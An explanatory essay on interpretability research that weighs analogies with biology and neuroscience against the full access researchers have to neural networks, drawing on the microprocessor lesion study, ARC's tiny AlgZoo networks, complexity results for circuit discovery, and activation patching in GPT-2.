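# Where natural-science analogies break down for interpretability research

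## What interpretability borrows from biology and physics

Interpretability research explains what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and machine translation, and the engineers who make them usually cannot say how a given network arrives at a given output. Interpretability researchers often describe their work as a kind of biology, neuroscience or physics, and they draw on those fields for advice about which experiments to trust and how much understanding to seek before expecting anything useful. Some of that advice fits networks well, but some of it developed under conditions that don't apply to them, such as neuroscientists being unable to record all the activity in a brain.

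### Networks, features and circuits

The artificial neuron began as a model of the biological one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces it to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not. Today's networks keep little of that model. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers the layers compute (the activations) change with every input. A "neuron" is one position in a layer, holding one activation.

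Training sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training run into four ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, an objective that scores the network's performance on the data, and a learning rule. In its simplest form the rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the objective (lower is better) and t for the step. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how much L would rise if that weight rose slightly. The rule moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, and η, the learning rate, sets how far. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step a great many times. For a language model, the data are text and the objective penalises poor predictions of the next word.

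No one writes down how to do the task at any point in this procedure. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, points out that people cannot write a program that classifies images but can train a network that does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses a phrase now common in the field, that networks "aren't built; they're grown". This is half right, because people do choose the architecture, the data and the objective. They do not choose the resulting mechanism, which is what interpretability researchers are trying to understand.

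Single neurons are mostly a poor starting point for interpreting a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that they are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so they look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons.

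The sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations x of the network under study as a weighted sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where the d's are a long learned list of directions and each f gives the strength of one direction on the present input. Training rewards a close match to x and penalises the use of many directions at once, so that on any one input nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers then read through the texts on which a direction is active and give it a label. The label is a human guess about what the texts have in common.

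A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues looked for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for the model's neurons, and traced which features drove which others on individual prompts. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas drove features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to drive the answer, Austin. The Dallas features also drove the answer directly. Because these traces described the stand-in, the team then tested them on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they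 had found with a prompt about Oakland, it answered Sacramento.

### The comparisons researchers make

Lindsey and colleagues mean the "biology" in their title seriously. They argue that training, like evolution, is a simple process with intricate products, and they compare features to cells and their own tools to a microscope. They also acknowledge that the comparison with cells is imperfect, because biologists can say what a cell is, while the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve. Their tools gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes. They use biology largely to defend their descriptive approach. They write that descriptive science paved the way for many of biology's conceptual advances, and that people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible.

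Josh Batson, who co-wrote the paper, put it more bluntly. "This is very much a biological type of analysis," he told MIT Technology Review. "It's not like math or physics." Futurism's article *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* repeats his remarks and likens the sparse autoencoder to an organoid, a miniature organ that biologists grow for experiments. The comparison is loose, because an organoid consists of the same kinds of cells as the organ, whereas a sparse autoencoder contains no part of the model under study, only a learned way of redescribing its activations.

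*Zoom In*, a 2020 article on circuits in image classifiers by Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed treating interpretability as a natural science, like biology or chemistry. At the time, the field had no agreed way to evaluate its methods. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item on the article, some researchers wanted a benchmark and others wanted to borrow standards from the study of human-computer interaction.

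Neuroscientists have offered more specific help. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend the three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed for the brain. They illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it adds decimal digits from the right and carries. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon. They find that interpretability has concentrated on implementation and neglected the question of what a system is computing.

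Simon and colleagues accept the biological label but also want a counterpart to physics, a mathematical theory of training that they call learning mechanics. They consider mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that seeks causal explanations, still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They think this is natural because functions that carry meaning are hard to describe mathematically, which is roughly Batson's point.

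### Five differences

Despite these similarities, neural networks differ from natural systems in five ways. Researchers can have complete access to a network and can intervene on it exactly and easily. People made it, trained it by a procedure they know, and will probably replace it within months.

The best list of interpretability's practical advantages over neuroscience is still a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. In it, Olah (2021) describes six advantages, plus a bonus, and urges his colleagues to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible".

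Two of the six concern access. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can show the animal a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record every neuron in a network on millions of images, without noise or fatigue, and can return to the same neurons the next day and find them unchanged. He can also read the network's full wiring, including the strengths of the connections, which are its weights. Neuroscientists work hard to obtain a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, and it still doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Olah and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring map was not enough to explain its behaviour. The missing strengths may account for part of that failure, but not necessarily all of it.

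Researchers can also intervene more freely on a neural network than on a brain. Optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, lets neuroscientists temporarily silence cells or make them fire. Anyone with a network's weights can ablate a neuron (switch it off), set it to any value, or edit a single connection. Olah's examples date from before large language models became the field's main focus. One group removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons. Another blinded a game-playing agent to one particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact. A third rewrote a large piece of a network by hand and put it back into the network.

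The other tool for establishing causes is feature visualization. The researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen neuron responds strongly, so whatever appears in the picture is there because it made the neuron respond more. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron detects more than an ear. Olah includes a caveat about the constraints that researchers impose to keep such pictures legible. The method suits images better than text because pixels, unlike words, can be changed gradually. The bonus on the list also makes experiments easier to run, since no animal suffers and no ethics board has to approve the work. Olah adds that researchers should think about whether networks might at some point deserve moral consideration themselves.

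Weight-tying, a design choice, is the most dated item on the list. Image networks of the kind Olah studied force many neurons to share the same weights, so that one edge detector serves every position in the picture. He estimated that the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early vision of InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier, has about 1,000, few enough for people to examine every one. The 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku are too many to examine by hand. Still, people design neural networks and can design them so that there is less to study.

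Olah's remaining advantage is that everyone can study the same specimen. Neuroscientists lose access to the neuron they reported on when the probe comes out or the animal dies, but interpretability researchers at different institutions could all look up unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 and find a car detector. However, a model can remain available and still become less interesting to study once newer models supersede it, a problem biologists don't have with mice. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. It was the company's current lightweight model when Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it in March 2025, but Anthropic has since superseded it.

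The list leaves out training, which Simon and colleagues treat as the main reason for optimism. They write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". In many complex systems, scientists must infer the governing equations from observations, but researchers who train a neural network already know the update rule and can record every weight, gradient and activation. Outsiders who study a commercial model seldom see its training data, and if the model is closed, they don't see the weights either.

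Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability the "strange science". Its researchers observe, conjecture and try to refute, as natural scientists do, but the networks they study are artificial and formal. People build them, and they are mathematical functions, which would normally call for proofs. Natural scientists look for a formalism to describe what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers already have the formalism and run experiments to understand it. In Marr's terms, they know essentially everything about the implementation and far too little about the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who can see and move every atom. But they still can't see the features, and must posit them much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

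Complete access to models has not been enough to understand them, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the advantages settle much. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi would agree. Olah still makes the comparison. In March 2026 he told Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, in a video talk that language models are easier to study than brains. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written by a neuroscientist, accepts his technical point but says he misjudged his audience. Many of the people who stayed in neuroscience did so because they want to understand animals.

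### Where the brain is easier

Brains also have advantages as objects of study, which *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* illustrates with a thought experiment. Aliens give investigators some AI systems, each unique and always running. The investigators cannot pause or copy the systems, have only 1960s technology, and can insert at most ten electrodes, each far larger than the circuits it touches. Hardly anyone would expect them to find where a system carries its reward signal, let alone to find it in roughly the same spot in every system. Yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found regions in the rat brain where electric current acts as a reward. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963, and according to the essay, the technique has worked in every vertebrate tested so far.

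The essay suggests several reasons. Brains are more sparsely connected than artificial networks. Long or widespread computation takes more energy, which favours keeping each computation in one place. Brain regions also specialise in fairly consistent ways, so researchers start with some idea of what the cells in a region are likely to do. For example, the substantia nigra, a small structure in the midbrain, has much the same location and function across people and even across species. Long-range wiring is mostly in place before birth, and later learning changes connections locally.

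An artificial network also has fixed wiring, and training changes only the strengths of its connections, but the wiring does not reserve a place for each function. If researchers train the same architecture again from different random weights, a given function may turn up elsewhere or spread over several layers. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks come to represent their inputs in similar ways, though they warn that this finding depends on how similarity is measured. Even similar representations would not tell an investigator where in the network to find a given function.

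It is less clear how much can be concluded from the reward experiments. The essay acknowledges possible publication bias and overselling, and that far more effort has gone into studying brains than networks. A commenter objected that a brain region where electrical stimulation is rewarding matches the human concept of reward closely but not exactly, and that the difference could be disastrous for anyone who relied on such a reading to control a very capable AI. Still, the region's stable location is a real advantage that networks lack.

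### A test for borrowed lessons

Some of these differences make networks easier to study than brains and others make them harder, so "networks are like brains, only easier" is a poor guide to which lessons to keep. People use analogies to project inferences from one case to another, as Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes an analogy's heuristic role, which is to suggest lines of inquiry, from its role in justifying a conclusion. Someone who builds a better tool after thinking about cells under a microscope doesn't need to defend the analogy, but someone who argues that interpretability should proceed in a certain way because biology did so and succeeded does.

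The crude form of that argument infers that two things which share several properties will share another, and it can justify almost any conclusion. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* notes that Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, placed deep analogical reasoning at the core of scientific research. Her account was more discriminating. She called the properties that two systems share the positive analogy between them, and the properties in which they differ the negative analogy. A lesson transfers only if the property that made it true in the source science is also present in the target. The number of similarities matters little, and differences matter only if they involve that property, in which case a single one can invalidate the lesson.

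Recording from more neurons was good advice in neuroscience because experimenters could see only a small sample of the cells at work, and the cells they missed might have held the explanation. A researcher who has a network's weights can read every activation on every input, so this recording bottleneck belongs to the negative analogy and the advice does not apply.

Another lesson from neuroscience, which He and colleagues pass on, is that the responses of individual neurons are often not enough to explain what a system computes. This is because brains spread a computation over many cells, each of which takes part in several computations. Polysemantic neurons show the same property in artificial networks, so the lesson applies there for the same reason.

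A lesson that fails the test may still be true, but the analogy no longer supports it. Anyone who wants to follow it must find a reason in the networks themselves.

The same test applies to advice about what research to do. The immediate aim of basic research is to understand something, whatever use may follow, while that of applied research is to solve a stated practical problem. People who compare interpretability to a natural science tend to favour basic research, and Olah has held that machine learning should put understanding first, as those sciences do. Biology's record supports patience, but patience worked there partly because cells stayed the same while biologists studied them. A researcher who spends two years on the circuits of one language model has no assurance that language models will stay the same. This difference is directly relevant to the current dispute over whether interpretability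 should become more pragmatic.

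## Complete access: a microprocessor and some very small networks

Many neuroscientists believe their biggest problem is a lack of data. They expect that if they could record every cell and map every connection, good analysis would turn the recordings into an explanation. Nobody can test this on a brain, but *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested it on a computer chip, which engineers already understand completely, by studying the chip the way neuroscientists study brains.

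### Lesions in a game console

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had stripped off its casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the electrical switches that make up a processor. From this wiring diagram they built a simulator that runs the original games and shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of one animal, and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so the games only started up.

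The researchers knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, because computer science students learn one. A processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoder switches on whichever units the instruction needs. To add two numbers, the arithmetic unit takes them from registers, which are small stores on the chip, and writes the sum back. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. The researchers could judge a method by how far it led towards this hierarchy.

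Jonas and Kording's lesion study is the counterpart of ablation in a neural network. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, but it stopped all three games for 1,560, two games for 200, and only one game for 186. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", since the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and we can learn little about what they do from which games need them at start-up.

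Jonas and Kording then looked for tuning curves, which in studies of vision plot how often a cell fires against some property of what the animal sees. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted a transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A small number of transistors had strong, clean tuning curves. They show five of these transistors, and they know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

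Correlations between transistors were misleading in another way. In the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders, most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how many of them switched together. Neuroscientists find the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation in brain recordings and often hope that it reveals how the cells interact, but in the chip very simple interactions produce it.

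Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip, much as a brain scanner does, and found rhythms that differed between regions and looked much like brain signals. These rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also tried Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps predict another signal. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. However, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

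Jonas and Kording used all the transistors at once only in their last analysis, dimensionality reduction, which replaces thousands of activity traces with a few underlying signals that approximately reproduce them. They chose six signals, because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the line that switches between reading and writing memory. These are discoveries about the chip, but someone who had made them would still not know how it adds two numbers.

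The wiring diagram had the same mixed value. The researchers needed it to build the simulator. But when they applied an algorithm for finding cell types to the wiring around three registers, it sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Some of the groups did match roles, such as holding a state from one clock tick to the next.

All these methods had complete, noise-free data, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result. Jonas and Kording suggest they needed experiments that separate one computation from the rest, methods that look for hierarchy, and above all better theories. If they had known that processors contain adders, for example, they could have looked for one.

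### Is a network more like the chip or the brain?

Jonas and Kording accept that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. A small team designed this chip over a few years, while brains evolved. Brains are also analogue and noisy, with many types of cell, and a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is smaller, more orderly and entirely predictable.

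That reply holds for noise and variety, but it doesn't cover redundancy. Forcing a single transistor on stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas brains have redundancy and can often shift a function away from a damaged area. Averaging over many units makes more sense when they contribute to the same function, so some of the methods may do better on a brain than they did on the chip.

The games were also an odd choice of behaviour. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in the program on the cartridge, and the processor runs whichever program it receives, so no lesion could have located Donkey Kong in the processor. Jonas and Kording partly concede this when they write that lesions would be far more meaningful if the experimenter also controlled which code the chip was running.

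A trained network resembles the chip in how completely researchers can access it, but in most other respects it is more like a brain. Its mechanism comes from training, its neurons are typically polysemantic, and nobody has a diagram of the mechanism to check an explanation against. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, as a brain's is in its connections, although a prompt to a language model acts a little like a program.

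Researchers can even write inputs that isolate one computation in a network, which Jonas and Kording could not do with the chip. Lindsey and colleagues did roughly this with the prompts about Dallas and Oakland that they gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku. So the failure on the chip does not predict failure on networks. But methods that summarise activity without any hypothesis about the computation gave misleading results on the chip even with perfect data, and the reason they did so also applies to networks. In 2017, Jonas and Kording themselves listed artificial neural networks among the engineered systems that people had built but still did not truly understand.

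### Networks with a few hundred weights

Complete access to a modern language model might not be enough to understand it simply because the model is so large. Very small networks avoid this problem. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, and invited others to explain them. Each has between 8 and 1,408 weights and was trained on a simple task. The largest that ARC more or less understands has 32 weights. The next largest on which it has spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC has not fully explained it.

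The models ARC has studied longest receive a sequence of numbers and must give the position of the second largest. They read one number at a time and update a short list of activations h:

h(t+1) = ReLU(A h(t) + b x(t))

Here x(t) is the current number, A and b hold weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

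With two neurons and two inputs there are 10 weights, and the second largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC gives a version with weights set by hand that never errs, and it is easy to follow. After the first input x₀, one neuron holds x₀ if it is positive and the other holds −x₀ if it is negative, so the first minus the second always equals x₀. After the second input, the two neurons hold

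ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

One neuron outputs zero and the other outputs the gap between the two numbers. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is x₀ − x₁, so the first position wins exactly when x₀ is smaller.

The trained version follows the same pattern less exactly. ARC divided the possible pairs of inputs into six regions. In each region, the difference between the scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. In four regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees a right answer. In the other two, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong only in a sliver of cases where the two inputs are nearly equal. From the width of the sliver, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

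This calculation is an example of what ARC means by an explanation, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from its weights rather than from running it on examples. ARC grades such estimates in two ways. One is to compare them with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting errors. Here, a handful of arithmetic operations gave an estimate as precise as one from tens of thousands of samples.

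The other grade, surprise accounting, is stricter. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation has to check in the weights and whatever remains surprising about the accuracy afterwards. One bit corresponds to a yes-or-no fact that could equally have gone the other way. ARC counts the explanation as complete if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. The total for the 10-weight network is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for the order of the coefficients in four regions and 22 for the near-equalities in the other two. ARC thinks this plausibly meets the standard.

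Going through regions one by one quickly becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-weight network, which is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. To analyze it, ARC turned to looking for features, as interpretability researchers do in large models.

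ARC worked out what some of the neurons compute. One records how much the newest number exceeds the largest so far, with the maximum starting at zero. Another adds that amount to its total one step later and so keeps a running maximum. Three more neurons build on these two. One of the three tracks the difference between the newest number and the largest number seen when a particular earlier one is left out. Such features help with the task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second largest. ARC used this principle to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reaches 99% accuracy. But its neurons don't match the trained network's one for one. In the trained network, most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected, and small approximation errors build up. ARC could not turn its findings into a good estimate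 of the trained network's accuracy.

Readers of the post have since made some progress on the same network. One described the combined input to four of its neurons almost perfectly (R² = 0.992) in terms of the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared, but had not looked at most of the other neurons. Another found that switching off almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, and that the hidden state moves along a spiral whose phase encodes position. When asked whether this could become an estimate derived from the weights, the second reader replied with a finer breakdown of the network but was unsure whether it was what had been asked for.

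Both readers learned a good deal about how the network works, and someone with a looser standard might call it interpreted. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets an unusual standard, under which an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it. The comparison with sampling is still a fair way to measure how much access helps, because sampling needs only inputs and outputs. Nobody in this work had shown that reading the weights does better than sampling for a network of 432 weights.

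It does in one case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) deals with multilayer perceptrons, plain networks that pass numbers from layer to layer, with random weights and many neurons per layer. The method uses the weights to calculate how each layer transforms statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and spreads. It is more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, though not necessarily for the same running time. The networks are untrained, and in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. ARC expects the inductive step, which would extend the result to trained networks, to be much harder.

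### How many experiments a circuit can need

Suppose researchers want only the circuit for one behaviour. With complete access, they can switch off any combination of parts and see what happens. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Switching off each head in turn takes 144 experiments. Testing every pair takes 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 experiments, or about 17 minutes at ten experiments a second. But there are 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and testing them all would take some 7 × 10²⁶ years even at a billion experiments a second.

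Removing components in pairs may not be enough, because networks can contain backups. If any one of three heads can supply the same piece of information, removing one or two of them changes nothing, and researchers would have to remove all three to see that they matter.

A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orderings, yet a child can sort one. Showing that circuits are hard to find requires ruling out shortcuts, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) try to do this for multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Their unit is the single neuron. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its perceptron layers, so the number of possible subsets has more than 11,000 digits.

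One problem Adolfi and colleagues study is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's output on one input with everything else switched off. They prove that this is NP-complete. A proposed answer can be checked quickly by running the circuit, but no known method finds one quickly in every case as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs, even checking a proposal becomes hard, and the problem falls into a class believed to be harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why a circuit can pass every test on one dataset and fail on another.

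Several related problems are also hard, including finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output and finding a small set to patch (overwrite with activations from another run). Keeping the network shallow does not help, and neither does accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest, at least under the kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues examined.

Some more modest requests are easy. A researcher can quickly find every neuron that responds strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, or a circuit that reproduces the output on one input and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. In GPT-2, the researcher could find a similar circuit of heads by switching heads off one after another, leaving each one off, until the output changes. The heads that were still on just before the last step form a circuit that reproduces the output, and it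 needs the last head switched off to do so. This takes at most 144 experiments, though the circuit may include many heads that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automated method, which removes components one at a time when the effect is small, gives interesting results because it is suited to this easier problem.

The three had already applied such proofs to the idea that complete access offers a shortcut. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) treats that idea as "folklore" among cognitive scientists. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), Adolfi and van Rooij reached a similar conclusion about minds, finding that the problem stays hard even without many of the other obstacles researchers face.

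### Do the hardness results describe real networks?

The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman draws on these results in *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. He observes that neuroscience and machine learning have been swapping aims. Neuroscientists increasingly rank models by how well they predict brain recordings, while machine learning researchers look for causal mechanisms and borrow or reinvent neuroscience's tools, such as tuning curves and ablation. He argues that prediction cannot replace explanation, because a prediction may rest on correlations that break when someone intervenes. But he doubts that the borrowed tools will provide the explanations. He cites "insurmountable" complexity barriers, evidence that interventions can attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and the long-standing finding that neuroscience's tools can fail on modestly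 complex circuits. He thinks these problems should worry neuroscientists at least as much as machine learning researchers.

"Insurmountable" is too strong because, as Gershman himself notes, the proofs concern the worst case. They typically work by encoding another hard problem in a network. They show that no fast method works on every network if the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, but not that networks trained on text or images are among the difficult ones. Fitting a network to its training data is also intractable in the worst case, yet engineers do it every day. Adolfi and colleagues propose translating the one-input problems into a standard form for which good solvers exist, and write that hardness "should not paralyze" the field. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

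Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes them easier to interpret, but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because crude methods would disagree even on an easy problem.

AlgZoo suggests that the number of subsets isn't always the obstacle. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons and therefore 65,536 subsets. A laptop could test them all, whereas the same search in GPT-2 would outlast the universe, yet the small network still has no full explanation. If nearly every neuron matters, as one reader found, then an exhaustive search for the smallest circuit would return most of the network, and the researcher would still have to explain it. Jonas and Kording had a similar experience with their complete list of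 lesions. Gershman is right that the tools fall short, but the proofs he cites only partly explain why. Researchers also need an idea of what the parts compute together, which a faster search would not supply.

### Who has the access

Everything so far assumes that the researcher has the model's weights. Only Anthropic has the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so nobody outside the company can repeat the Dallas experiment on the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied. Outsiders can send a closed model prompts and read its replies, but they cannot read its activations or switch off any part of it. They can run similar experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the most capable models are usually closed. Researchers need a further argument to apply a finding from an open model to a closed one.

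Experiments on a large model take a lot of compute even with full access to its weights, because every ablation requires running the model again. The stand-in that Lindsey and colleagues trained for Haiku has 30 million features, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Testing every pair would take more than 14,000 years at a thousand tests a second. Tracing only the features that are active on a given prompt is feasible, but each trace explains only that prompt. Explaining a single prompt is a local question, which is the easier kind in the results of Adolfi and colleagues.

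AlgZoo's models are public and run on any computer, so an amateur has the same access to them as ARC. With a closed model, an outsider has less access than a neuroscientist, who can record from some of the cells. Complete access seemed to make the advice to record from more neurons obsolete. That advice is sound again for closed models, but only the company that owns the model can follow it.

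## Exact interventions: two experiments on language models

Neuroscientists learn what a part of the brain does largely by interfering with it. In the oldest method, the lesion study, researchers destroy tissue in an animal, or find a patient who has lost some to a stroke, and look for what the animal or patient can no longer do. Lesions seldom have clean borders, they can cut fibres that only pass through the area, and the rest of the brain may adapt before anyone runs a test. Optogenetics, which uses light to control cells, is much more precise, because the light acts within milliseconds and only on cells that researchers have made sensitive to it. But light scatters in tissue, some of the chosen cells don't become sensitive enough to respond, and a flash can make cells fire together in patterns that never occur naturally.

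Gershman explains in his essay for The Transmitter that when silencing or stimulating particular neurons changes behaviour in a specific way, researchers typically conclude that those neurons are responsible for it. They may be wrong because they accidentally disturbed something else, or because the result has another explanation even though they disturbed only what they intended. Exact edits to a network rule out accidental disturbances but not alternative explanations. Two experiments on language models, nearly four years apart, give an idea of how serious the remaining problem is.

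### Copying activations from one run to another

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The task suits this kind of work because the answer is a single word and researchers can vary the names, places and objects freely. Researchers still use it, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such sentences right.

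The basic tool for finding the parts responsible is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a network into another run to measure its causal effect. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. The sentence above can serve as the clean prompt. In the corrupted prompt, "Mary" replaces the second "John", so that the right continuation becomes "John". The researcher then does the following:

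1. Run the network on the clean prompt, store all the activations, and record the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Call this Mary's lead.
2. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and record Mary's lead again. It should now be low or negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but overwrite the output of one component, such as a single attention head, with its stored output from the clean run. Let the rest of the network carry on from there and record the lead.

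The result is usually expressed as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose Mary's lead is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after the patch. The recovery is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so patching this one head restores three quarters of the difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the lead. The recoveries of different heads need not add up to 1, because heads can be redundant or depend on one another.

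The direction of copying also matters. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a head is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the head is necessary for that answer. If two heads are interchangeable, each may be sufficient without being necessary.

Wang and colleagues used several kinds of causal intervention to identify a circuit of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. "Name-mover" heads produce the right answer, and "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) suppress the wrong one. In outline, the network detects which name has occurred twice, suppresses it and copies the other.

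Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was faithful, meaning that it performs the task about as well as the whole model; complete, meaning that it includes everything the model uses for the task; and minimal, meaning that it includes nothing else. The tests supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. As far as the team knew, this was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Twenty-six heads is still a lot for one kind of sentence, and researchers have since found smaller circuits in models that they trained to have few connections.

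### How an exact patch can mislead

When researchers ablate a head, heads in later layers can partly compensate, as other regions can after a brain lesion. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a lead of 3.0, and ablating it makes a later head add 1.5 more than usual. The lead falls only to 2.5, so the ablated head looks unimportant. In a network, unlike a brain, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding every later head's output at its value from the unablated run, and the lead then falls to 1.0. Both measurements are correct. The drop of 0.5 measures the net effect of removing the head, and the drop of 2.0 measures its contribution in the intact model.

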